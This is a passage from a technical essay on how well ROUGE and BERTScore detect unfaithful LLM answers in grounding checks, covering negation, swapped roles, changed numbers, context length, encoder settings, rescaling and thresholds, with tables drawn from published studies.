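A second test by Hanna and Bojar is more worrying for a grounding check. Each example had a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of it, and an independent human translation. When the independent translation was the reference, BERTScore gave the corrected version a higher score than the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. When the corrected version was the reference, the independent translation should have scored higher than the faulty one, even though the faulty one shared most of its wording with the reference. BERTScore's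 accuracy on this harder test was between 44% and 50% for every type of error except untranslated words, where it was 73%. BLEU's accuracy stayed below 13%. A grounding check often resembles the harder test, because an LLM that has just read a passage tends to reuse its wording even when it gets a detail wrong.

### The original validation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on the 2018 data from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, which included human ratings of translations from 149 systems across 14 language pairs. When they averaged the scores for each system, almost every measure correlated well with the human ratings. For German to English, the correlation was 0.971 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore F1.

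Single sentences are harder to score. For these, Zhang and colleagues used the Kendall correlation, which is based on how often two measures put a pair of items in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

| Translation into English from | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Czech | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| Finnish | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.264 |

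BERTScore beat BLEU in every row. Ignoring ties, 0.550 means BERTScore agreed with people on just over three quarters of the pairs, and the 0.264 for Chinese means it agreed on about 63%. Random guessing would get 50%.

The test on image captions included ROUGE and covered the 12 systems entered in a 2015 captioning challenge. The human measure was the percentage of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. Each image had about five human captions as references, and a caption's BERTScore was its highest score against any of them.

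| Score | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.09 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.11 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.89 |
| BERTScore recall with idf | 0.92 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |

The 0.89 correlation is weaker evidence that BERTScore beats ROUGE than it appears, because it holds only for recall. F1, which Zhang and colleagues recommend in general, reached only 0.32, and precision had no useful relation to the human judgements. With only twelve systems, one or two unusual ones can also change a correlation substantially.

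BERTScore precision is the version closest to measuring faithfulness, so its weak result matters here. It also did poorly in a smaller test against human ratings of how well shortened texts kept the original meaning. The correlations were 0.64 for BERTScore recall, 0.58 for F1, 0.51 for ROUGE-L and 0.36 for BERTScore precision. These ratings come closest to comparing a text with its source, but they also penalise omissions.

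The translation and caption tests used human-written references, and none of the paper's tests had people check whether a source supported each claim in the output. The paper's correlations are therefore not evidence that BERTScore can detect hallucinations.

### Similarity is not support

BERTScore measures how similar the tokens of two texts are. It does not identify claims or check whether they follow from the passage.

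Lightning AI, whose software computes both scores, has a short demonstration. The reference is "the weather is freezing".

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| it is cold today | 0.25 | 0.9254 |
| it is warm outside | 0.25 | 0.9145 |

Lightning AI presents this as a success for BERTScore, which ranks the right sentence higher while ROUGE does not separate the two. The result is less reassuring for a grounding check, because a sentence that contradicts the reference scores 0.91, and a threshold would have to fall in a gap of 0.011 to separate it from the paraphrase. Scores bunch near the top partly because BERT gives even two random words fairly similar embeddings, as *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) explains. Zhang and colleagues provide an optional rescaling that spreads the scores out without changing their order.

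Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore is also poor at detecting factual errors. In one of their 560 examples, the reference had Hungary closing its border with Serbia on Monday night, but the translation had Tuesday. People ranked the pair 413th for similarity, while BERTScore ranked it 135th. The encoder represents "Monday" and "Tuesday" similarly because they can fill the same gaps in a sentence, as can "recalled" and "withdrew". *FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, found that the "4" in one sentence matched the "40" in another with high similarity.

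Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, argue that similarity is the wrong thing to measure, so better token matching wouldn't help. Their example is the reference "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine" and the candidate "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia". The two are very similar in meaning in that they share a topic and a kind of event, but the candidate is a terrible translation. Malin and colleagues make the same objection to using embedding-based scores to measure faithfulness, since two sentences can score as similar just because they share a topic.

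Chen and Eger propose entailment models instead, which predict whether one text follows from another. Unlike BERTScore F1, entailment has a direction. If the passage is "A truck hit the gate", the answer "A vehicle hit the gate" is faithful. If the two sentences are swapped, the answer is unfaithful because the vehicle might not be a truck. Matching hyponyms in ROUGE 2.0 is risky for the same reason. Swapping the sentences only exchanges BERTScore's precision and recall, so F1 without idf weights stays the same.

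## Which unfaithful answers still score high?

An unfaithful answer can still score high because many serious errors barely change the words that ROUGE counts or the embeddings that BERTScore compares.

The table gives ROUGE F1 scores against the heater passage for Answers C and D and for a new Answer E, "The company never recalled the heater in March after two units caught fire."

| Answer | Error | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
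|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Swapped roles | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| D | Added claim | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| E | Negation | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

All three are unfaithful, and all three score far above the faithful Answer A, which got 0.24 on ROUGE-1.

### A changed number, date or name

Answer B copies the passage but moves the recall from March to May. BERTScore precision is the average of each answer token's best match, so we can work out what such an error costs. Suppose an answer has n tokens. All but one have an identical counterpart in the passage, with a similarity of 1, and the best match for the remaining token has a similarity of s. Then:

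P = ((n − 1) × 1 + s) / n = 1 − (1 − s)/n

One wrong token lowers BERTScore precision by about (1 − s)/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and s is the wrong token's similarity to its closest match in the context. The drop is approximate because changing the month also slightly shifts the embeddings of the words around it. For ROUGE-1 precision, s is 0, so the drop is 1/n.

If "May" has a similarity of 0.9 with "March", the error costs Answer B 0.008 in BERTScore precision and 0.083 in ROUGE-1 precision. Longer answers dilute the error further:

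| Tokens in the answer | Loss in ROUGE-1 precision | Loss in BERTScore precision (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

A 200-token answer with one wrong dose is almost indistinguishable from a perfect copy under either score.

The changed month lowers Answer B's ROUGE score ten times as much as its BERTScore. ROUGE still scores Answer B far above Answer A, the faithful paraphrase, because each harmless synonym in Answer A lowers the score as much as the wrong month does. BERTScore probably puts the two answers in the same wrong order, but with a smaller gap. With the made-up similarities from the previous section, the precision of the content words was 0.845 for Answer A and 0.992 for Answer B.

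Hanna and Bojar found a similar pattern in real sentences. They took essays by non-native English speakers that several annotators had corrected independently, left one to five errors in each sentence, and scored these sentences against another annotator's corrected version. The remaining errors lowered the average BERTScore by only 0.009 to 0.019 compared with the same sentences fully corrected, and sentences with five errors still averaged 0.812. In another of their datasets, two correct translations of the same German sentence averaged only 0.587 against each other. The comparison is rough because the essay errors were mostly grammatical and the two datasets differ in other ways, but shared wording raised the score much more than errors lowered it.

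BERTScore handles numbers poorly because its encoder treats them as text, not as quantities. *FinNuE* reports a BERTScore of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%. (ROUGE-1 would be 6/7, or 0.86, if the program ignores the percent sign.) "Revenue increased by 4%" also scored higher against the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). BERT's tokenizer keeps "4" and "40" as single tokens but splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", which leaves pieces without a good match in the other sentence.

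*FinNuE* also tested this on thousands of sentences, altering a number in each one in several ways and checking whether BERTScore rated the closest number above the furthest. It did so 92% of the time after random changes and 83% after systematic ones, such as shifted dates or extra decimals. BERTScore can therefore detect differences between numbers when the rest of the sentence stays the same. When the researchers compared changes across different sentences, accuracy fell to 67% for random changes and to 48%, no better than guessing, for systematic ones.

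The test across sentences is closer to a grounding check, where one threshold has to work for every answer. But *FinNuE* measures the size of a change as a plain difference, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as a bigger change than going from 2 to 10. This may explain some of the poor result. Size also matters less for faithfulness, because even an answer that gives 2% as 3% is unfaithful.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches for damaging edits that BERTScore does not penalise. The program often found changes to numbers, dates and pronouns. In one translation, changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%. When the researchers turned such edits into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the edits escaped a penalty in only some of the sentences.

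The ROUGE score for a wrong name depends on whether the name appears in the article. The article about the London mayoral race mentions both Sadiq Khan and Zac Goldsmith. If an answer names Goldsmith where the article has Khan, "Goldsmith" still counts as a match in ROUGE-1. The invented "Nigel" is not in the article, so it counts as one unmatched token. ROUGE-1 can therefore miss an intrinsic error completely while penalising an extrinsic one.

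### A negation or a lost condition

Answer E contradicts the passage by adding one word, "never". All 12 of the passage's tokens still appear in the answer, so ROUGE-1 recall is 1.00 and precision is 12/13. Its F1 of 0.96 is higher than Answer B's 0.92 because adding "never" leaves one token unmatched only in the answer, while changing the month leaves one unmatched in both the answer and the passage.

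Removing stopwords can make this worse. El-Haj (2026) warns in *Arabic Financial NLP* that generic stopword lists can delete words that carry negation or uncertainty. If the list includes "never", Answer E scores 1.00.

BERTScore also finds an identical word for every token except "never". The reversal can affect the score only through a poor match for that token and any effect "never" has on the embeddings around it, which may be small. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT on incomplete statements such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT always gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in the positive statements but never in the negative ones, where it still favored completions such as "bird" for the robin.

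That experiment is indirect evidence because it tested BERT's predictions, whereas BERTScore uses BERT's embeddings. More direct tests gave similar results. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews four of them. One scored 20 sentence pairs with BERTScore and a related measure and found high similarities for negated sentences. Another damaged sentences step by step, and scores stayed fairly high for negation but fell for the other kinds of damage. The two largest studies, which included BERTScore, found that most automatic scores were unreliable for negation and differed strongly from human judgement.

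An answer that replaces a word with its opposite can also score high. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) examined translations that get the sentiment of the original wrong, and concluded that BERTScore does not adequately capture a change of one word to its opposite. In translations from Arabic and Spanish, segments with a critical sentiment error averaged only about 8 BERTScore points lower than segments without one, while nonsense translations scored far lower.

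An answer can also score high after losing a condition, just as it can after losing a negation. El-Haj invents a company announcement with the sentence "It expects an improvement next year if demand stabilises." Changing "if" to "as" makes the recovery in demand sound certain, but the new sentence still scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1. Hanna and Bojar's results suggest that BERTScore may not do much better with such small words. On the German sentences, it ranked the correct translation first 75.5% of the time overall, but only 42.9% of the time in examples built around function words. The dataset was small, and its function-word examples include tag questions such as "aren't you?", so this is only weak evidence about words like "if" and "not".

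An answer can also leave out the condition. "It expects an improvement next year" turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, but every word in it matches, so ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L precision are all 1.00. BERTScore precision would also be close to 1.

He and colleagues saw a related effect when they cut off the ends of human-written news summaries and scored what remained against other human summaries. As they cut more, BERTScore precision rose enough to offset the fall in recall, so F1 did not drop. They suspect this happens because different summaries of the same article overlap more at the beginning than at the end. Precision is usually the better guide to faithfulness, but it cannot detect an omission that changes the meaning of what is left.

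### Swapped roles

Answer C, "Two units recalled the heater in March after the company caught fire", uses exactly the same words as the passage, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.00. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.73 because swapping "the company" and "two units" breaks the three bigrams, out of 11, that joined them to neighbouring words. ROUGE-L falls to 0.67 because only "recalled the heater in March after" and "caught fire", eight of the 12 tokens, stay in order. Rearranging a sentence without changing its meaning can lower ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as much, as in Lin's example, "the gunman police killed".

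If BERTScore used one fixed embedding per word, it would also give Answer C a perfect score, because every token would match its own copy. Any penalty comes from the effect of context on the embeddings. "Company" gets a somewhat different embedding next to "caught fire" than next to "recalled", and the more the two embeddings differ, the more the score drops.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of error on two sets of question pairs, each with paraphrases and non-paraphrases. The first was 5,000 pairs from the question site Quora, where the non-paraphrases are related but different questions. The second came from PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), whose pairs differ by swapped words. A typical pair is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The table gives the AUROC for ranking paraphrases above the other pairs.

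| Method | Ordinary pairs | Word-scrambled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERT classifier trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT classifier trained on both kinds | not reported | 0.831 |

The two scores perform almost equally on ordinary pairs. On scrambled pairs, ROUGE-L is close to guessing, while BERTScore keeps a real advantage, so its contextual embeddings carry some information about who did what to whom. Zhang and colleagues describe BERTScore's drop as slight, but its 0.685 is still weak for a grounding check, since a scrambled non-paraphrase scores higher than a true paraphrase in nearly a third of comparisons.

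A BERT classifier trained only on ordinary pairs did worse than chance on the scrambled ones and tended to rate them as more likely to be paraphrases. With scrambled examples in its training data, it reached 0.831. BERT can learn to use word order for this task, but BERTScore compares embeddings without any such training.

PAWS is also an easier test than choosing between Answer A and Answer C. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) notes that even the PAWS paraphrases with the least overlap share many words with the original sentence. It also found that all the scores it examined rely on lexical overlap. The faithful answer in a PAWS-style comparison therefore gets credit for shared wording too, while Answer A gets almost none. Hanna and Bojar's harder test, where BERTScore did no better than chance on most error types, is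 closer to the heater case.

### An added claim

Answer D repeats the passage and adds "injuring one child". All 12 of the passage's tokens match, so ROUGE-1 recall is 1.00. The answer has 15 tokens, so precision is 12/15 = 0.80. Recall cannot detect this error, because adding text to an answer never lowers recall. ROUGE-N as Lin first defined it is a recall measure, so Answer D gets a perfect score on it.

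BERTScore recall also stays close to 1. For precision, the dilution formula extends to several tokens. If k of an answer's n tokens have no exact match, and their best matches have an average similarity of s, precision falls by k(1 − s)/n. Suppose the best match has a similarity of 0.5 for "injuring", 0.4 for "child" and perhaps 0.9 for "one", which can match "two". The average is 0.6, so BERTScore precision for a 15-token answer falls by 3 × 0.4/15, or 0.08. The same three tokens lower ROUGE-1 precision by 0.20.

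Vague additions may lower the score even less. *Computational Analysis of Semantic Connections Between Herman Melville Reading and Writing* (2026), which uses BERTScore to look for links between literary texts, reports that very short, generic sentences got high precision without any meaningful similarity, because their broad content can match many contexts. By the same reasoning, an unsupported "This is a serious problem for the company" would lower the score less than a specific invented detail with unusual words. Some of that difference is reasonable, since the specific detail may do more harm, but a model that pads its answers with unsupported generalities would be penalized little.

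### The same errors scored against whole articles

The heater passage is one sentence long, while real retrieved context often runs to several paragraphs. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) ran the controlled experiment that comes closest to a grounding check, because they scored summaries against the source document instead of a human-written reference. They took 500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and made two versions with up to three errors in each summary. One version had swapped names and pronouns, and the other had mainly negated verbs and words replaced by their opposites. Some sentences offered few places for an error, so the summaries averaged 1.6 errors in the first version and 1.3 in the second.

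| Summary scored against its article | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, written by a journalist | 10.61 | 2.56 | 9.32 | 83.76 |
| With wrong names and pronouns | 10.33 | 2.49 | 9.10 | 83.21 |
| With negations and opposites | 10.92 | 2.52 | 9.55 | 83.26 |
| Random summary from the collection | 5.44 | 0.39 | 4.94 | 80.08 |

The inserted errors lowered BERTScore by about half a point (on a scale of 0 to 100), while a randomly chosen, unrelated summary scored 3.7 points lower than the original. The originals aren't always faithful either (the summary of the London article mentions a year that isn't in the article), but the altered versions are no better supported.

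Negations and opposites raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, probably because negating a verb adds words such as "did not", which a long article usually contains somewhere. Each extra matching word increases precision, recall and F1. In another example, from Gabriel and colleagues, replacing "increased" with "decreased" in a sentence about Scotland's renewable energy left ROUGE-L unchanged.

On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L again rose slightly when the errors were negations or opposites. But on summaries of conversations, both scores fell with every kind of error, and ROUGE-1 dropped from 26.55 to 23.23 when names and pronouns were wrong. BERTScore fell by about half a point in all three collections.

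Gabriel and colleagues conclude that ROUGE-2 and BERTScore generally measure factual consistency well, and that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are often invalid for it. For BERTScore, they base this on its average score, which fell steadily as the number of errors rose. But a steady fall in an average over 500 summaries can still be tiny. A system that has to accept or reject a single answer can't rely on the half-point drop, because phrasing alone can move BERTScore by more than that between two faithful answers.

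Results from He and colleagues look better than those from the studies of negation because a metric passed their tests if its average score kept falling as they added more errors, however small the fall. They swapped names, nouns and verbs within human-written summaries and negated some of the sentences, using other human summaries as references. BERTScore passed all of these tests, but its score often falls too little for a threshold to catch a single error.

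### Do newer encoders help?

Replacing BERT with a newer encoder that produces better embeddings might fix some of these weaknesses, but there is little sign that it would help with numbers. *FinNuE* repeated its tests with FinBERT, which is BERT trained further on 1.8 million financial documents, and the results stayed within two percentage points of the original BERT's.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 newer text embedding models on financial text and found that they consistently struggled with decimals such as 8.67, large integers such as 3035 and numbers with commas such as 3,035. Training on financial text did not reliably improve their handling of numbers. These findings apply to BERTScore only indirectly, because the models produce one embedding for a whole text, while BERTScore compares tokens.

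Anschütz and colleagues tried to improve how encoders handle negation. They trained MPNet, a more recent encoder that also gives each sentence a single embedding, on about 62,000 sentence pairs, most of which were either negations or paraphrases of each other. They then measured how far the similarity score fell when a translation contained one deliberate error. Higher numbers mean a larger drop.

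| Change to the translation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Text added | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Training made the encoder much more sensitive to negation and somewhat more sensitive to opposites. It barely changed the encoder's sensitivity to numbers, and it cut the penalty for a wrong name to a third of its earlier size. The training pairs were largely negations and opposites, so the encoder got little training in treating a changed number or name as an error. A developer repairing BERTScore this way would probably need training examples for each type of error, and would have to check that improving detection of one didn't weaken detection of another.

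## How much of the disagreement comes from how the metrics are set up?

ROUGE and BERTScore can disagree about an answer in scale, ranking or verdict. Against the heater passage, Answer A, the faithful paraphrase, has a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.23, and Answer B, which gives the wrong month, has 0.92. With the made-up similarities used earlier, their BERTScore precision is about 0.85 and 0.99. The metrics differ in scale here, but both rank B above A.

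The scores differ in scale, with Answer A getting 0.23 from ROUGE and 0.85 from BERTScore, but both metrics rank the unfaithful Answer B higher. With a threshold of 0.5, ROUGE flags Answer A and BERTScore accepts it. If a developer raises BERTScore's threshold to 0.9, the verdicts agree, but both metrics then flag the faithful Answer A and accept the unfaithful Answer B.

When two metrics rank answers in the same order, a developer can always find thresholds that make their verdicts match. Differences in ranking are harder to resolve. In the foreign-cars example, ROUGE-1 ranks the sentence about travel above the paraphrase, while Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to do the reverse, so no thresholds that separate the two sentences can make the metrics agree. Part of this disagreement arises because ROUGE matches strings and BERTScore matches embeddings, but several settings also change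 the ranking.

### Precision, recall or F1

Suppose an answer copies a 12-token sentence from a 300-token retrieved context. The answer is faithful, but only ROUGE-1 precision reflects this. Precision is 1.00 because all 12 tokens match, while recall is 12/300, or 0.04, and F1 is 0.08.

ROUGE-1 F1 is twice the number of matching tokens divided by the combined length of the two texts, so it tends to rise with the length of the answer. Against a 300-token context, a 100-token answer with 80 matching tokens and 20 invented ones has an F1 of 160/400, or 0.40, about five times that of a short answer copied exactly from the context. Precision ranks the two correctly, with 0.80 for the longer answer and 1.00 for the copy.

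BERTScore F1 drops much less for the copied sentence, because every context token gets some credit. If the other 288 tokens have an average best match of 0.5, recall is (12 + 288 × 0.5)/300, or 0.52, and F1 is 0.68. So a developer who compares F1 scores sees 0.08 against 0.68, while precision is 1.00 for ROUGE and close to 1 for BERTScore. (It isn't exactly 1, because the copied sentence gets slightly different embeddings without its neighbours.)

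*Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026), a paper on generating text with game theory, scored entire retrieved passages as if they were answers to real questions. The passages had about 355 tokens and the reference answers averaged 7.5, and the F1 was 4.9 out of 100. Only 0.9% of the tokens in the reference answers were missing from the passages, so the answers' precision against the passages would be about 99 out of 100. Swapping the two texts doesn't change F1, so a grounding check that used F1 would also give these well-supported answers 4.9.

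Recall is the better choice for testing correctness against a short known answer. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses ROUGE-L recall as its main word-overlap score because precision and F1 penalise answers that are correct but wordy. In a grounding check, the reference is usually much longer than the answer, so precision is the better choice.

The choice matters even when the two texts have similar lengths. Graham compared versions of ROUGE on summaries scored against human-written references. These are the correlations with human assessment for three of them, with stopwords removed and no stemming:

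| | Precision | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.704 | 0.656 | 0.604 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.700 | 0.652 | 0.601 |

Longer text can also score lower on precision. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared 14 image-captioning models using word-matching precision and an LLM judge that accepted paraphrases. Under word matching, models with longer captions appeared to hallucinate more, with a correlation of 0.94 between length and hallucination rate. The paper attributes this to the counting method, because extra content words increase the total faster than they add matches. Qwen3.5-4B had the worst word-matching precision (0.313) but the best precision according to the judge (0.879). Length affects a grounding check less, since the context usually contains more than the answer, but a wordy paraphrase would still lose ROUGE precision.

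### Longer contexts

A longer context raises ROUGE precision by chance, because common words are more likely to occur in it. If a word makes up a share p of ordinary text and each token is an independent draw, a context of m tokens contains the word at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m.

| Share of ordinary text | 12-token context | 300-token context | 3,000-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
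| 1 in 20 | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 500 | 2% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

These figures are rough because real words cluster by topic, but clustering often makes the problem worse. If the retrieved context is a long file of accident reports, "injuring", "one" and "child" may all appear in reports about other products. If they do, Answer D's ROUGE-1 precision rises from 0.80 to 1.00, even though its injury is invented.

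Unrelated texts share word pairs by chance less often than single words. In the experiment by Gabriel and colleagues, summaries of unrelated articles scored about half as high as the real summaries on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, but only about 15% as high on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs.

ROUGE-L takes word order into account, but it can still give a high score to an answer that swaps who did what, because it allows gaps of any length between matching words. Answer C, which swaps the company and the units, has a ROUGE-L precision of 0.67 against the heater passage. If the context contains the passage twice, precision rises to 0.83, and with three copies it reaches 1.00. With three copies, the matching subsequence takes "two units" from the first, "recalled the heater in March after" from the second, and "the company" and "caught fire" from the third.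 Contexts seldom repeat a sentence word for word, but a long document about one subject reuses the same names and verbs, which can raise precision in the same way.

BERTScore precision also rises with context length, because each additional context token is another possible match for each answer token. Apart from small shifts in the embeddings, adding tokens can't make the best match worse. A threshold that suits short contexts will therefore be too lenient for long ones with either score.

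### Whole context or best sentence

Scoring the answer against one sentence of the context at a time removes most of these chance matches, but the software then has to combine the scores. Suppose an answer copies one sentence of a ten-sentence context and scores 0.10 against each of the others. The maximum is 1.00 and the average is 0.19. The maximum is closer to a check for whether support exists anywhere in the context. *FEQA* (2020), which tested automatic scores against human judgements of faithfulness, computed ROUGE against each source sentence separately and tried both the average and the maximum for BERTScore.

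Taking the maximum can underrate an answer that correctly combines facts from two sentences, because neither sentence alone matches all of it. *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020), a framework for evaluating summaries, instead scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, averages the few best matches, then averages over the summary's sentences. Using the best two matches worked best for ROUGE, and the best three for BERTScore. The framework uses F1, which does less harm here because each comparison is between two single sentences.

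They tested this on the 2,000 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had asked people to check. The table gives the correlation between each score and the human judgements of faithfulness.

| Text that each summary was scored against | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore (RoBERTa-large, layer 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summary | 0.199 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Whole source article | −0.047 | 0.179 | −0.034 |
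| Best-matching source sentences | 0.361 | 0.311 | 0.178 |

When summaries were compared with the whole article, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore had no useful relation to faithfulness. Matching by sentence made ROUGE-1 the best score in the table and put it ahead of QAGS, which reached 0.250 and takes far more computation. QAGS uses one neural model to write questions about the summary and another to answer them, once from the summary and once from the source, and then compares the answers. Koto and colleagues estimate that running it on a standard test set of 11,490 news articles takes about 229,800 questions.

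BERTScore then overtook ROUGE when the researchers changed its encoder. With RoBERTa-base, a smaller network, and embeddings from layer 10, its correlation rose from 0.178 to 0.476. Which score looks better on these 2,000 summaries therefore depends on the settings. The researchers chose the encoder and layer using the same summaries, so 0.476 is probably optimistic. They call for tests on articles and summaries of more varied lengths.

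How the answer is split also affects BERTScore. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) compared two ways of computing BERTScore precision for each sentence of a long medical summary. Encoding each sentence on its own gave a correlation of 0.46 with human labels of faithfulness, compared with 0.36 for encoding the full summary before scoring its sentences. Neighbouring sentences influence each other's embeddings when they are encoded together, which may make the comparison less accurate.

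### The encoder, the layer and the input limit

For English text, the software by Zhang and colleagues uses RoBERTa-large by default and takes embeddings from layer 17 of 24. It supports about 130 encoders, and its documentation recommends DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli for the closest agreement with human ratings. A newer package, modern-bert-score, uses ModernBERT-base by default, according to its *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*. Two developers can therefore run "BERTScore" on the same answer and get different numbers. Zhang and colleagues ask users to publish a short code with their results that records the encoder, the layer, the software version, and whether they used idf weights or rescaling.

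The model layer that BERTScore uses can determine which metric does better in a comparison. Koto and colleagues describe layer 24 of RoBERTa-large as the recommended setting, but Zhang and colleagues' table lists layer 17, and the last layers generally agree less well with human judgments. The BERTScore column above therefore probably understates what the standard settings would achieve. For RoBERTa-base, Zhang and colleagues recommend layer 10, and Koto and colleagues arrived at the same layer. Zhang and colleagues chose their layers using translation data. For faithfulness, Koto and colleagues found that layer 13 of RoBERTa-large worked best.

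The encoder also limits how much text BERTScore can compare. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) warn in the documentation for the latest release, *bert-score 0.3.13*, that the score is undefined for texts longer than 510 tokens and that the program cuts off anything beyond that. (BERT and RoBERTa accept 512 tokens, including two special markers.) Lightning AI's *BERT Score* also trims long texts to a maximum length.

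If a system puts five 300-token passages into its prompt, the retrieved context has 1,500 tokens, but BERTScore uses only the first 510. It may therefore flag a faithful answer that relies on the fourth passage, because that passage is cut off. ROUGE has no such limit, so it can match the same answer in full. BERTScore also cuts the answer at 510 tokens, so it ignores any invented claim after that point.

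*ItColBERT* (2026), a paper on Italian search models, shows how much text a token limit can remove. In one collection with a median document length of 2,666 tokens, neural models with a 512-token window encoded only 20.2% of the tokens. BM25, a standard word-matching method, indexed every document in full and appeared to have the advantage. Splitting the documents into overlapping chunks and using each document's best chunk score raised the share of relevant documents among the top 100 results from 0.685 to 0.755, the same as BM25's. Although this test was about search, comparing ROUGE with a truncated BERTScore has the same flaw, because ROUGE covers the full text and BERTScore covers only part of it.

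Splitting the source works for grounding checks too. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) searches the whole source for the passages most similar to each summary sentence and scores the sentence against those, instead of truncating the source. The size of the pieces matters. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) tested four sizes with a check based on GPT-4, which can read long texts. Scores from pieces of 1,024 tokens agreed better with human judgements than scores from the full text did, while scores from pieces of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens agreed less well.

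### Why BERTScore values bunch together

Raw BERTScore values occupy a narrow band. Zhang, Kishore and Wu write in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* that scores from RoBERTa-large often fall between 0.85 and 0.95. Their optional remedy starts from a baseline, which is the average BERTScore of a very large number of randomly paired sentences. The software then stretches the scores so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

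rescaled score = (raw score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With a baseline of 0.80, a raw BERTScore of 0.90 becomes 0.10/0.20, or 0.50, after rescaling. In the sample run in the software's documentation, a raw F1 of 0.959 rescales to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83, the typical raw score for two unrelated sentences.

The same threshold therefore can't work for both metrics. A threshold of 0.5 would flag most of the human summaries that Casola and colleagues scored against each other with ROUGE-L, but with raw BERTScore it would accept two sentences picked at random. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes BERTScore more selective, but ROUGE would then flag almost anything that isn't a copy.

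Rescaling makes BERTScore easier to read but adds no information. With a baseline of 0.80, the scores for Lightning AI's two weather sentences would change from 0.9254 and 0.9145 to 0.627 and 0.573. This makes the gap five times as wide, but it does the same to every other difference, including those from harmless changes of phrasing. The verdicts stay the same if the developer converts the threshold with the same formula.

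If the developer turns on rescaling but forgets to convert the threshold, a threshold of 0.85 chosen for raw scores would flag the sample run above. The baseline also comes from pairs of single sentences. An unrelated answer has many more chances of a good match against a context of several hundred tokens, so it may score well above zero even after rescaling. Lightning AI's tool and modern-bert-score both leave rescaling off by default.

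### Why a good AUROC can still give bad verdicts

AUROC depends only on ranking, so neither rescaling nor the choice of threshold affects it, but a developer still has to choose a threshold. Suppose that with short contexts, two faithful answers score 0.90 and 0.94, and two unfaithful ones score 0.82 and 0.86. A threshold of 0.88 separates them. With longer contexts, the faithful answers score 0.96 and 0.98, and the unfaithful ones score 0.90 and 0.92. The AUROC is 1 in each group, but the same threshold now accepts all four answers, including the two unfaithful ones.

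In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) measured how often this happens, using nine of the labelled datasets in *TRUE*. For each metric, Opitz fitted a curve on eight datasets to convert the score into a probability that a text is faithful, then classified a text in the ninth as faithful if its probability was above one half. This imitates a developer who sets a threshold with whatever labelled data is available. The comparison included BERTScore precision but not ROUGE, and the metric most similar to ROUGE was BLEU.

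| Dataset | BERTScore AUROC | BERTScore accuracy | BLEU AUROC | BLEU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.730 | 19.1% | 0.602 | 18.5% |
| MNBM (the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues) | 0.655 | 87.9% | 0.493 | 89.8% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.871 | 79.9% | 0.846 | 74.5% |
| Average of all nine | 0.701 | 60.7% | 0.665 | 56.6% |

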